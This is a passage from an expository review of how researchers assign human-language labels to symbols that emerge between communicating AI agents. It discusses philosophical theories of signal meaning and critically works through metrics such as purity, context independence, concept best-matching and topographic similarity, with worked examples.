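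Small errors cause a different problem. Suppose when the sender emits symbol 7, the goal is at the green landmark 98% of the time and at each of the other two 1% of the time. The symbol still carries about 1.42 bits, but it no longer strictly rules out any landmark, so it doesn't guarantee that the goal is at the green one. Skyrms accepts that the content of a signal often can't be put into a clause beginning with "that". The label GREEN names only the most likely landmark and leaves out the other probabilities, which does little harm when green is 98% likely but a good deal more when it is 60% likely.

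Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver does not need Skyrms's content. To act well, it needs to know how the world probably is, and it gains nothing from also learning how far the probabilities have moved. If nine goals in ten were at the green landmark, a perfectly reliable symbol for green would carry only 0.15 bits, but the label GREEN would be as accurate as before, so a low number of bits does not count against a label. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the content could instead be the list of probabilities given the signal, here ⟨0, 1, 0⟩, but sees no need to declare one list *the* content.

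The objection is stronger for acts, since there is little point in telling a receiver how the probabilities of its own acts have changed. Godfrey-Smith thinks that signals in such simple systems have the force of an order, and cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that simple signs both describe the world and direct behaviour. If Millikan is right, "it is green" and "go to the green one" are each half the meaning of symbol 7, and English has no ordinary word for the whole meaning.

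### Borrowed names

Computer scientists had a version of this problem long before agents invented their own symbols. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized programs whose parts had names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what the program is supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, the researcher most of all. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", a term Melanie Mitchell later used in an account of common fallacies about AI, according to *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

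An emergent symbol's index is already a name like G0034. The researcher adds the English word after training and can base it on thousands of games, so the researcher can use GREEN to report a finding, which a programmer can't do with a hopeful name for an unfinished loop. McDermott's test is still useful for readers. Suppose they see a transcript with "4 7" in place of "GOTO GREEN", beside a record of the receiver moving towards the middle of the landmarks on 4 and turning to the green one on 7. Most people would probably come up with "green" for 7, but probably fewer would come up with "go to" for 4.

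In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (1990) asked how the meanings of symbols could belong to a system itself rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared a program that only relates symbols to other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. He proposed grounding the names of categories in sensory representations.

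The English label is clearly parasitic in this sense. If every researcher forgot the word GREEN, the agents would still use symbol 7 for green landmarks, because that connection is in their weights and doesn't depend on an interpreter. Emergent symbols therefore avoid the dictionary problem, at least in part, but symbol 7's connection to green landmarks doesn't make "green" the right English word for it.

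### If meaning is use

One reply to all these doubts is that they rest on too strict a standard. Lewis described a case of signalling without mentioning what the signals mean, then remarked, in a passage that Franke quotes, that "nothing important seems to have been left unsaid". If meaning is use, then once we know when the sender emits symbol 7 and what the receiver does in response, there is no further fact about its meaning for a label to get wrong. A label that predicts this use is correct as far as it goes, and two labels that predict the same use are both correct, just as we can give the same height in feet or in metres.

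This seems the right standard for most purposes, but it leaves open which uses count. Franke finds the idea appealing but hard to make precise, and discusses the case of fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of female *Photinus* and eat the males that respond. Both kinds of female therefore produce the flash, yet it seems wrong to translate it as "a mate or a predator". Franke suggests that a message means a state only if senders came to use it in that state because of how receivers respond, and receivers came to respond that way because senders used it in that state. Males evolved to approach the flash because mates sent it, not because predators did, so on this account it means only "mate".

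Franke's criterion affects how we translate GREEN. Training rewarded uses of the symbol that brought the receiver to a single green landmark. When the researchers later added a second one, the receiver stopped between the two. "The midpoint of the green landmarks" is the better translation if we count everything the agents are now disposed to do, but if we count only the uses that training rewarded, "the green landmark" is right and the midpoint is a side effect. Franke concedes that the notion of a behaviour evolving for a reason is vague, and it is no clearer for a network whose weights changed a little after every batch of games.

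### Five claims that a label can make

A researcher who writes GREEN beside symbol 7 could be making any of five claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it says about symbol 7 | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand for an index | GREEN is another name for symbol 7. | The researcher also writes GREEN for symbol 12. |
| Correlation with a feature | The sender emits 7 more often when its goal is at a green landmark. | Over many games, the sender emits 7 equally often whatever the colour. |
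| Effect on the receiver | Getting 7 makes the receiver go to the green landmark. | The receiver goes there just as often when it gets a different symbol and everything else stays the same. |
| Same role in new contexts | The agents also use 7 in this way in situations absent from training. | With a new arrangement of landmarks, the sender switches to another symbol or the receiver goes elsewhere. |
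| Possession of the human concept | The agents mean by 7 what English speakers mean by "green". | The agents apply 7 to green landmarks but can't apply it to other green things. |

Evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for the next. A symbol can have an effect without correlating with what the sender sees, if the receiver always goes to the green landmark on 7 but the sender emits 7 at random. It's easier to miss that a symbol can correlate with the receiver's act without affecting it. If the receiver can observe the sender's gaze and follows it to the landmark, symbol 7 could carry the full 1.58 bits about the receiver's act while having no influence on it. *Signals that make a difference* criticises Skyrms's measure because the measure captures the information that a signal carries about acts, whereas a signal can explain its own origin only if it affects them.

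The claim about human concepts is also the hardest to establish, because even a complete record of behaviour would fit several translations if Quine is right. It can be easy to refute, though. The separate symbols for red landmarks and red agents are enough to show that RED didn't cover everything the English word does. Mordatch and Abbeel's remark that the labels are for visualization commits them only to using the labels as shorthand. They claim much more when they write of interpretable concepts, and readers need different evidence to accept that claim.

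## Matching single symbols to concepts by counting

To check the claim that symbol 7 correlates with green landmarks, a researcher can run a few thousand games, record each symbol with the target that prompted it, and count how often each concept appears with each symbol, looking for concepts that appear much more often with one symbol than with the others. Several research teams have published such counts, usually as a score for how well a whole vocabulary fits a list of human concepts.

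### Purity in the photograph game

The 463 kinds of thing in the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues fall into 20 broader categories, such as mammals, weapons and vehicles. The sender emits one symbol per game, so there is no question of which part of a message carries the meaning. The researchers scored the symbols by their purity:

1. For each of the 463 concepts, find the symbol that the sender emits most often when the target shows that concept.
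2. Group together all the concepts that have the same symbol.
3. Find the most common category in each group.
4. Purity is the share of the 463 concepts that belong to the most common category of their group.

For example, a group made up of cow, horse, dog and gun has three mammals out of four, so its purity is 75%. The first step keeps only the symbol the sender uses most often for each concept, so a symbol used for 51% of cat pictures counts the same as one used for all of them.

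The researchers tried two sender designs. The "informed" sender compares the two photographs feature by feature, while the "agnostic" sender is a generic network without that built-in comparison. The researchers also tried giving the agents either the image-recognition network's final scores for 1,000 categories or the visual features from the layer before.

| Sender | Picture data | Symbols available | Symbols used | Games won | Purity |
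|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | category scores | 100 | 58 | 100% | 46% |
| Informed | visual features | 100 | 38 | 100% | 41% |
| Informed | category scores | 10 | 10 | 100% | 35% |
| Informed | visual features | 10 | 10 | 100% | 32% |
| Agnostic (four runs) | either | 10 or 100 | 2 | 99% | 19–21% |

Success was almost the same in every run, but purity varied more than twofold, so success is a poor measure of how well the symbols fit human categories. Purity was slightly higher when the agents received category scores, as expected, since people chose those categories and the scores already sort the pictures by them.

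Purity was above chance in every run (p < 0.001), but the margin is unclear. The paper describes one column as the difference between observed and chance purity, with entries from 15 to 27 points. For the sender with a purity of 19%, the entry is 15, which would put chance at about 4%. Chance can't be that low, because purity is at least the share of concepts in the largest category, and with 463 concepts in 20 categories, that share is at least 24/463, or 5.2%. The column probably gives the chance level instead. If so, purity exceeded chance by only 4 to 6 points for the two-symbol senders and by 15 to 19 for the informed senders.

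However, low purity doesn't necessarily mean the labels are bad. A sender with two symbols produces only two groups, so at most two of the 20 categories can count as correct. If the categories were all the same size and half of them were living things, a sender that perfectly separated living from non-living things would have a purity of 10%.

Lazaridou and colleagues read the two-symbol codes as a noisy version of "living-vs-non-living". They based this on looking through the results, and they don't report how often the symbols agreed with it. It can't be the whole meaning, because the agents won 99% of their games. If one symbol meant only that the target was living and the other that it wasn't, the receiver would have to guess whenever both photographs showed living things or neither did. At least about half of all random pairs are like this, whatever the proportion of living things, so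 the agents would win at most about 75% of their games.

The receiver compares the two photographs, so a translation such as "the more animal-like one" is more plausible. A researcher who counts only what the target shows, and not what the distractor shows, will miss this.

To keep the agents from relying on details of particular pictures, the researchers also tried a variant of the game in which the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target was a dog, the sender might get a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The informed senders still won 100% of their games, and their purity rose from 41% to 45% with 100 symbols and from 32% to 37% with 10. The agnostic senders won 92% and 98%, with purities of 23% and 28%. Purity rose much more, to 70%, when the researchers also trained an informed sender to name images.

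Using different photographs rules out shortcuts such as comparing the brightness of patches, but two pictures of dogs can still share features like fur or grass, so the symbols might stand for those features rather than for dogs. Researchers later ran a stricter test with images of pure noise.

### Two scores for a whole vocabulary

Counting is harder when a message has several symbols and describes several concepts, because the researcher doesn't know which symbol goes with which concept. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, met this problem in a grid world where the sender has to convey tasks like "collect two blue blocks". They borrowed a method from machine translation, IBM model 1, which estimates how strongly each word of one language goes with each word of another from many paired sentences, ignoring word order.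 From its estimates they calculate a score called context independence:

CI = (1/|C|) Σ_c p(v_c | c) · p(c | v_c).

Here C is the list of concepts, and v_c is the symbol v with the highest p(c | v), the one that most reliably indicates concept c. The factor p(c | v_c) is how often the concept is present when the sender uses that symbol, and p(v_c | c) is how often the sender uses that symbol when the concept is present. The score is 1 only if every concept has a symbol that the sender always uses for it and never for anything else on the list.

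Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, instead look for the best possible dictionary. They count how often each symbol v occurs in messages about each concept c, which gives a number q(v, c). They then choose a set B of symbol–concept pairs in which no symbol and no concept appears twice, so that the counts of the chosen pairs add up to as much as possible:

CBM = max_B Σ_(v,c)∈B q(v, c) / Σᵢ max(mᵢ, lᵢ).

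In the denominator, mᵢ is the number of symbols in message i and lᵢ is the number of concepts it was meant to convey. If every message has one symbol and one concept, the denominator is the number of messages.

As an invented example, take 100 one-symbol messages about targets that are red, orange or blue:

| | Red | Orange | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol 1 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Symbol 2 | 0 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
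| Symbol 3 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 35 | 100 |

With three symbols, we could find the best of the six possible dictionaries by trying them all. With 50 symbols there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴, so Carmeli and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. It first turns the counts into costs by subtracting each count from the largest, which is 35 here. This gives costs of (5, 25, 35) for symbol 1, (35, 30, 0) for symbol 2 and (30, 20, 35) for symbol 3. It then subtracts the smallest cost in each row from every cost in that row, which leaves (0, 20, 30), (35, 30, 0) and (10, 0, 15). It would do the same for any column without a zero, but every column here already has one.

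The algorithm then looks for a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and column. In our example it immediately finds one, which matches symbol 1 with red, symbol 2 with blue and symbol 3 with orange. When there is no such set, it adjusts the entries in the table until one appears, without changing which assignment has the lowest total.

The three chosen pairs account for 30 + 35 + 15 = 80 of the 100 messages, so the best-match score is 0.80. For context independence, the most reliable symbols turn out to be the same ones:

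- red: 30/35 × 30/40 ≈ 0.64
- orange: 15/30 × 15/20 ≈ 0.38
- blue: 35/35 × 35/40 ≈ 0.88

The average is about 0.63, which is lower than the best-match score mainly because of orange. Symbol 3 is a fairly reliable sign of orange, but the sender uses other symbols for half of the orange targets.

A score of 0.80 is not enough to justify printing RED, BLUE and ORANGE in a transcript. Of the 40 times the sender uses symbol 1, 10 are for orange targets, so a reader who trusted the label RED would be wrong a quarter of the time. To judge a single label, we need to look at that symbol's row in the table.

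The scores can also be low when every label is right. Suppose a sender uses two symbols equally often for blue and never uses either for anything else. BLUE is a perfect label for both, but blue contributes only 1 × 0.5 to context independence, and the best match can include only one of the two symbols. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) describes context independence as effectively penalizing synonyms, and *Developmentally motivated emergence of compositional communication via template transfer* (2019) notes that some consider it restrictive for this reason.

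### How trained agents score

Bogin and colleagues compared their agents with two artificial senders. The first chose symbols at random and scored 0.01 to 0.03. The second used a fixed but arbitrary sequence of symbols for each task and scored 0.09 to 0.17, although its code was perfectly consistent. On the same tasks, agents trained with the best version of their method scored 0.30 to 0.62.

In a referential game, agents trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method succeeded 91% of the time and had a context independence score of 0.03. Agents trained by the new method succeeded 99% of the time and scored 0.40 on the same measure. The researchers caution that the score depends on the numbers of symbols and concepts, so scores can be compared only between set-ups where both numbers are the same.

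They also print one code that scored 0.74, for tasks with five colours and three numbers. Its most common message for one yellow object is "7 6", for two it is "7 0" and for three "7 3". Red works the same way, with 2 in place of 7. A dictionary with one symbol for each of the eight colours and numbers translates the most common message for 12 of the 15 colour-number combinations. The exceptions are "8" for two blue objects, "9" for three blue objects and "1" for three grey ones. The label BLUE is always right for symbol 8, but a search of the transcripts for 8 would miss some messages about blue objects.

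Carmeli and colleagues used a game in which the sender has to pick out a set of targets that share a feature, such as all the red ones. In one version, the objects have five attributes with ten possible values each, which gives 50 concepts. Each message is about one concept. With one-hot symbols, the agents were 86% accurate, but the sender used only 18 symbols and the match score was 0.38.

That score is about as high as it could be with so few symbols. If all 50 concepts came up equally often, 18 labels could be right for at most 18/50, or 36%, of the messages. The sender must have used many of its symbols for several concepts each. The concepts that share a symbol might have something in common that matters to the agents, but each label can name only one concept in its group, and the rest count as errors.

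When the researchers switched to symbols made of six binary digits, the sender used 50 of them, accuracy rose to 92%, and the match score rose to 0.73. A more common measure, the adjusted mutual information between messages and phrases, hardly changed (0.72 and 0.74), so it would not have shown the difference. With rules that combined four concepts, the match scores fell to 0.24 and 0.23. Carmeli and colleagues conclude that neither kind of code was as compositional as natural language.

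They also found that small samples inflate the score. Batches of 100 messages scored higher than larger samples, and the score stabilized only above about 500 messages. This happens because the best match can include pairings that occur by chance. A single one-symbol message about one concept, for example, always scores 1.00. The 0.80 in our example would probably drop a little if we collected more messages.

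Two years later, the same researchers reported perfect matches in *CtD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026). Their agents first practise on sets of targets that share exactly one concept, then describe objects by combining several concepts. The match score was 1.00 for both the 50-concept game and a game with pictures of coloured shapes. Without the first stage, the scores were 0.25 and 0.47 respectively.

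Labels fit these symbols extremely well, in large part because of how the agents were trained. An "oracle" chose the sets of targets using the researchers' own list of concepts, and the researchers made the vocabulary the same size as that list. The sender also transmitted a learned vector for each symbol instead of a one-hot vector. Agents can therefore learn one symbol for each human concept if their training singles out those concepts. When the researchers encoded the same 50 concepts as QR codes, the agents were 95% accurate after both stages, but the match score was only 0.17.

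### Sequences as words

A single meaning may take more than one symbol to express. In *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, Bhardwaj (2025) trained two transformer networks, a sender and a receiver, to communicate about six shapes in two colours using the letters a to f. Bhardwaj assigned meanings to the sender's sequences by sorting them into tables, first by colour, then by shape, then by both.

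In the combined table, e, d and b occur only with red, while a, f and c occur only with blue, and each red letter has a blue counterpart. For example, a red T is "ee" or "eee" and a blue T is "aa" or "aaa". A vertical red line is "b", and a horizontal one is "bb" or "bbb". Bhardwaj concludes that the choice of letters encodes colour and the sequence encodes shape.

RED therefore seems a good label for the letter e, but also for d and b. If the sender used the three letters about equally often, red would contribute only about a third to context independence. No letter stands for a single shape, since "e" alone means a diagonal cross, "ee" a T and "be" an upright cross. The tables list sequences but not how often the sender used them, so we can't calculate error rates like the one for RED in the invented example.

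Bhardwaj also plotted the letters' embeddings in two dimensions. The red and blue letters formed separate groups in the receiver but not in the sender, perhaps because the sender gets the colour directly as input. Each plot has only six points, so the grouping in the receiver is weak support for the colour labels.

Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, automated the search for meaningful sequences. Their algorithm counts how often every sequence occurs with every set of concepts and selects the pair with the highest mutual information, a measure of how well the presence of one predicts the presence of the other. It then deletes that pair from the records and repeats the process. In five emergent languages, the average meaningful unit was between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols long, so Boldt and Mortensen consider it unsafe to assume that each symbol is a word. Several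 forms for one meaning were more common than several meanings for one form, which makes scores that penalise synonyms seem rather harsh.

A dictionary made by counting can be unreliable for communicating with the agents. In *Speaking Your Language*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) built one for agents that refer to a hidden number by its position in a row, then sent its entries to the receivers. The receivers picked the right number 90% of the time for entries such as "first in the row", but 36% of the time for whole-message entries such as "just to the right of 15". Guessing would have given 20%, and the agents' own messages succeeded more than 98% of the time.

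### Where counting runs out

All these methods need a list of concepts in advance. Carmeli and colleagues limit their method to data that come with correct descriptions, and Boldt and Mortensen assume that someone has already broken the meanings into separate items. The choice of list affects the result. If we merge red and orange into "warm" in the invented example, symbol 1 occurs with warm targets 40 times out of 40, so the label WARM is never wrong. But the best-match score falls from 0.80 to 0.75, because symbol 3 also means "warm" and has no concept left to match. Context independence rises from 0.63 to about 0.75, if we take symbol 1 as the symbol for warm. The best-match score therefore favors the original list and context independence favors the merged one, but neither score was designed for comparing lists.

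One-to-one matching can also give a symbol a label other than the concept it occurs with most often. Suppose symbol 1 occurs with red 10 times and with orange 9 times, while symbol 2 occurs with red 8 times and never with orange. Matching symbol 1 to red leaves orange for symbol 2, for a total of 10. Matching symbol 1 to orange and symbol 2 to red gives 17, so the algorithm labels symbol 1 ORANGE, although the sender uses it more often for red. This is the best dictionary with one entry per concept, but a researcher who labelled each symbol separately would label both RED.

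More data wouldn't help with either problem, or with features that always occur together. If all the red targets in the example, and no others, were round, the columns for "red" and "round" would be identical, and so would every score calculated from them. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* describes an algorithm with a similar limitation. It groups messages by a feature of the picture and looks for positions where the symbol never changes within a group, but it doesn't always distinguish features when one determines the other.

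Even partial overlap can mislead. Boldt and Mortensen tried their algorithm on English captions, using the labelled objects in each photograph as the meanings. It paired "cat" with cats, but further down its list it paired "bride" with a dining table and a tie. We can spot that error because we know what "bride" means. A researcher doesn't already know what an emergent symbol means, so to catch the same error they would have to show the sender a bride without a table.

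## When a symbol's meaning depends on its position or on the question asked

A dictionary of single symbols has one entry for each symbol, regardless of its position in a message. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, trained a sender whose messages don't fit this format. It described things like cats and sofas in up to ten symbols. For 32% of the mammals, the message began with 95 and then 10, while for 36% of the vehicles it began with 68 and then 95. Symbol 95 is therefore common in both kinds of message, but in different positions. A one-to-one dictionary, such as the one behind the concept-best-matching score, can include only one of the two meanings.

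### A questioner and an answerer

Meaning can also depend on what the other agent has just sent. Kottur, Moura and colleagues studied this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), using a game with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles (such as dotted or filled). The answerer, A-BOT, gets one of the objects. The questioner, Q-BOT, gets a task, an ordered pair of attributes such as colour and shape. Q-BOT sends one symbol, A-BOT replies with one, and they repeat this once. Q-BOT then guesses the two values, for example "purple, square". Both agents get a reward of 1 if the whole guess is right and −10 if it isn't.

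The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, in three increasingly restrictive settings. The agents always learned the training objects perfectly, but their scores on new objects varied a great deal:

| Q-BOT's symbols | A-BOT's symbols | A-BOT has a memory | Both values right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
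| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Random guessing would get both values right about 6% of the time and at least one right about 44% of the time. The test was small. The percentages fit a total of 78 games (13 objects with six tasks each), so the three scores in the fourth column would correspond to 20, 30 and 58 games.

With 64 symbols each, the agents used a codebook. A-BOT mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies to identify the whole object. There are 4,096 possible pairs of replies, so an object could have several pairs. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for the filled red triangle. Only the pair has a meaning, so neither 14 nor 31 means "red" by itself. A new object has no entry in the codebook, which explains the low score.

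In the second setting, A-BOT had exactly as many symbols as there are colours, shapes and styles combined, and Q-BOT had one for each attribute. The agents still didn't use one symbol per value. Q-BOT conveyed the whole task with its first symbol: X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style, in either order. A-BOT then only had to identify one of 16 pairs of values, which it did by what the researchers call "set partitioning". In an invented example, a first reply of 5 could narrow the options to blue triangle, red circle, green square and purple star, and the second reply would pick one of these four. The two replies together convey a colour and a shape, but neither reply stands for either one. The second reply can't be interpreted without the first, and symbol 1 means something different in each round.

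For the third setting, the researchers cut A-BOT's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so it couldn't tell the rounds apart. Q-BOT now asked about one attribute at a time, with X for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. If the object is a blue triangle and the task is shape and colour, Q-BOT sends Y and gets 1, meaning "triangle", then sends X and gets 1, meaning "blue". The symbol 4 means red, star or solid, depending on the question.

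Suppose a researcher tallied A-BOT's symbols against the objects without recording the questions, and all tasks were equally common. A third of the time, symbol 1 answers a question about colour, and the object is certainly blue. The rest of the time it answers a different question, and the object is blue in one case out of four. The share of blue objects is therefore

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2.

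The share of triangles would also be 1/2. BLUE would look like a mediocre label for a noisy symbol, although the code has no noise. If the dictionary's entries paired each question with its answer, such as "X, then 1", every entry would be right for the training objects.

Kottur and colleagues labelled whole exchanges in this way. They arranged all 144 possible exchanges for a task in a tree and labelled each branch with what the objects and tasks that led there had in common. On new objects, the errors seemed to come mostly from A-BOT, which answered appropriate questions incorrectly. When Q-BOT asked for a colour, it still ended up with a colour, but sometimes the wrong one.

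### Patterns across a whole message

Two recent methods try to find such larger units automatically. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* looks for symbols at fixed positions. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Group the messages by a property of the picture, such as the first shape or whether both shapes are filled.
2. In each group, find the positions where every message has the same symbol.
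3. If several positions vary together, record their symbols as a combination.
4. Discard any position that has the same symbol in all groups.

The researchers trained ten senders and ten receivers on pictures of two shapes, each an empty or filled square, an empty or filled circle, or a cross. The second shape could have any of four spatial relations to the first, which makes 100 combinations. They gave every sender 100 pictures of each combination and kept only the messages that the sender used for at least 15 of them.

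In the code they describe in most detail, messages have ten symbols, seven of which never change. Every message has the form 13, 12, *a*, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, *b*, *c*, and the algorithm found these patterns in the other three positions:

| Picture | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two empty circles | 12 | varies | varies |
| Empty squares or crosses | 12 | 10 | varies |
| Two filled squares | varies | varies | 10 |
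| Two filled circles | varies | 10 | 10 |
| A filled square and a filled circle | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The meaning of symbol 12 depends on its position. It is the second symbol of every message, where it conveys nothing, but as the third symbol it is associated with empty shapes. A researcher who checked only whether each message contains a 12 would find it in all of them and conclude that it was meaningless.

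The algorithm found no pattern for the spatial relation, and the researchers conclude that no message conveys it. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the method supports, because step 2 accepts only symbols that never vary within a group. If a sender used one symbol for 90% of the pictures with one shape above the other, the algorithm would miss the pattern. But the messages clearly left out a lot, since receivers picked the right picture only 23.5% of the time. With two other ways of processing the image features, they were right 36% and 27% of the time.

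The agents did much better with photographs of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas and wheels, reaching about 95% accuracy. The algorithm found 12 to 25 rules for each sender, but for at least one sender each rule took up the whole variable part of the message and stood for a single value. One such rule, printed as 4, 18, 18, 4, 4, 18, 4, stands for skateboarding. The researchers call this language largely holistic and acknowledge that their method may struggle with such languages. The code that usually failed therefore has tidier patterns than this more successful one, which contains little that resembles a word.

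### Patterns that could be luck

Some of these patterns rest on very few cases. Only four of the 100 combinations have two filled squares, one for each spatial relation. Suppose a position has two equally common symbols that are unrelated to the picture. The chance that *n* messages all have the same symbol there is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ = (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 1/8 for four messages. With three such positions, the chance that at least one is constant is 1 − (7/8)³, or about 33%. The 10 at the end of the messages for two filled squares could easily be an accident. For pictures with two empty shapes there are 36 combinations, and the chance of a constant symbol at a given position is about one in 34 billion. The link between 12 in third place and empty shapes is therefore not a matter of luck.

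The researchers don't report a permutation test, which is the usual check. In this test, they would shuffle the messages among the pictures, run the algorithm again, and repeat this many times to learn how many rules it finds by chance. They also don't check the rules on combinations that the algorithm hadn't used, or say how many skateboarding photographs that rule is based on. In the set-up with shapes, all ten senders yielded the same number of rules, but they trained with the same population of receivers, so they don't amount to ten independent experiments.

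Shuffling would not rule out the possibility that an algorithm has found real patterns in messages that communicate nothing. In the 2018 experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues also examined untrained agents with random weights, which succeeded no more often than chance. Their messages for similar objects were still somewhat similar, because a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. To rule out this explanation, researchers would also have to run the algorithm on an untrained sender's messages.

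### Runs of symbols

CSAR (for count, select, ablate, repeat), the algorithm of Boldt and Mortensen from the previous section, looks for runs of symbols anywhere in a message. Their own small example has three messages: "s" for a square, "s t" for a square with a cross in it, and "c t" for a circle with a cross in it. The weight of each pair of run and meaning is its mutual information:

I(F; M) = Σ p(x, y) log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

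The sum covers four cases, because the run and the meaning can each be present or absent. The result is 0.92 bits for "t" and the cross, which always occur together, and 0.25 bits for "s" and the cross, which occur together once.

Suppose the algorithm selects "t" and the cross. Deleting them leaves two uses of "s" for a square and one of "c" for a circle. The weak link between "s" and the cross disappears because "t" already accounts for the cross. A pair's weight can't rise from one round to the next, which helps keep out accidental pairings among the leftovers.

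Since nobody knows the true units of an emergent language, Boldt and Mortensen first tested CSAR on artificial languages that they had generated from known dictionaries, with complications such as synonyms, ambiguous forms and meaningless filler. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery of the dictionary, CSAR scored 0.79 when only exact matches counted and 0.90 with partial credit. The better of two established translation models scored 0.38 and 0.73. Most of CSAR's errors were near misses, with one extra or missing symbol or meaning. It did worst with small samples, overlapping forms and meanings that don't break down into parts, all of which are likely in emergent languages.

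It found many sensible units in human language. It matched "ed" at the end of English words with the past tense, and "Member States" with the German *Mitgliedstaaten*. In captions, it matched "skier" with a person and skis together. But its 100 most confident pairs for captions include "snow" with skis, "street" with cars and "bathroom" with sinks, so errors like the one about "bride" aren't limited to low-confidence pairs.

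For the emergent languages, the researchers measured synonymy as the entropy of the forms for a given meaning, and polysemy as the entropy of the meanings for a given form. Synonymy ranged from 1.04 to 2.99 and polysemy from 0.58 to 1.64. In bits, 2.99 corresponds to about eight equally common forms for one meaning. Synonymy was higher than polysemy in every language. Boldt and Mortensen suggest this is because training penalizes ambiguity, which leads to wrong choices, but doesn't penalize a sender for having several ways to convey the same thing. In one game with only 16 attribute values, the algorithm listed 223 pairs of forms and meanings.

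The lists show how little a single symbol can reveal. In a game with pictures of coloured shapes, the first six entries pair symbol 29 with ellipse, gray, green, rectangle, triangle and white. In a more abstract version, where messages describe rules, "7 7" is paired with "not blue" and "7 28" with "red or yellow". It's hard to imagine one English word for 7 that covers both. Some of these entries may also be accidental, like "snow" for skis.

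### Similar things, similar messages

Many researchers measure how regular the whole language is at this stage, instead of trying to label anything. The standard measure is topographic similarity. For every pair of inputs, we calculate how different the inputs are, for example by counting the attributes on which they differ. We also calculate how different their messages are, usually as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Topographic similarity is the Spearman (rank) correlation between the input differences and the message differences. A high value means that similar inputs tend to get similar messages.

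In the earlier compositional code, "7 2" means a green circle, "7 5" a green square, "3 2" a red circle and "3 5" a red square. The messages for any two objects differ in as many symbols as the objects differ in attributes, so the score is 1. Exchanging the messages of the two squares lowers the score to −0.5, although the language still identifies every object. The second symbol still gives the shape, but the meaning of the first now depends on the second, so 7 means green before a 2 and red before a 5. This language follows a simple rule but would look irregular to anyone who expected each symbol to have one meaning.

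Low scores are therefore ambiguous. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points out that synonyms and free word order also lower topographic similarity, although human languages have both. *Loves* and *adores* can appear in nearly identical sentences, but a measure that compares forms treats them as unrelated.

### Success on new combinations

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents that can describe a blue circle after training only on blue triangles and red circles must have a word for "blue" and a word for "circle". Their sender describes an object with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and the receiver has to reconstruct the value of every attribute. The researchers held back 10% of the combinations for testing and kept only runs in which the agents had learned the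 training set almost perfectly.

Besides topographic similarity, they used a measure called positional disentanglement, which is 1 if each position in the message is informative about only one attribute:

posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ).

Here L is the length of the message, sⱼ is the symbol at position j, and H(sⱼ) is the entropy of that position. The position gives the most information about the attributes a₁ and a₂. A third measure does the same for symbols regardless of their order.

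Success on new combinations correlated with at least one of the three measures (p < 0.01) in only 4 of 141 settings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a correlation has to be about 0.8 to reach that threshold. The results from one setting, where objects had two attributes of 100 values each, are more convincing. Among languages that succeeded on more than 98% of new combinations, topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 and positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72.

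The researchers analyzed two of these languages, both over 99% accurate on new combinations, by shuffling symbols among the messages and giving the results to the receiver. In the more orderly language, the third symbol mostly conveyed the first attribute and the second symbol mostly conveyed the second. When the researchers kept the third symbol in place and shuffled the other two, the receiver still got the first attribute right 89% of the time. When they kept only the first symbol in place, it got the first attribute right 1% of the time and the second 3%. Yet when they shuffled only the first symbol, the receiver got both attributes right just 61% of the time. The first symbol settled cases that the other two left ambiguous, so it had no fixed meaning that a dictionary could list.

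In the other language, shuffling any one of the three symbols reduced the share of fully correct answers to between 3% and 8%. No symbol meant much without the other two, yet the agents handled new combinations almost perfectly. Success on new inputs therefore doesn't show that a message contains parts that deserve English labels.

It is safer to infer generalization from compositionality than the other way around. Of the languages with a positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% worked for more than 80% of new combinations. New receivers also learned the more compositional languages faster.

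These results also suggest that the poor scores in Kottur and colleagues' experiment, which used 64 objects, may owe as much to the small number of objects as to the large vocabulary. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents failed on every new combination when two attributes had ten values each, but did very well when each had 100 values, without any restriction on memory. Even in the successful settings with the fewest possible messages per object, the agents needed about six times as many possible messages as objects on average.

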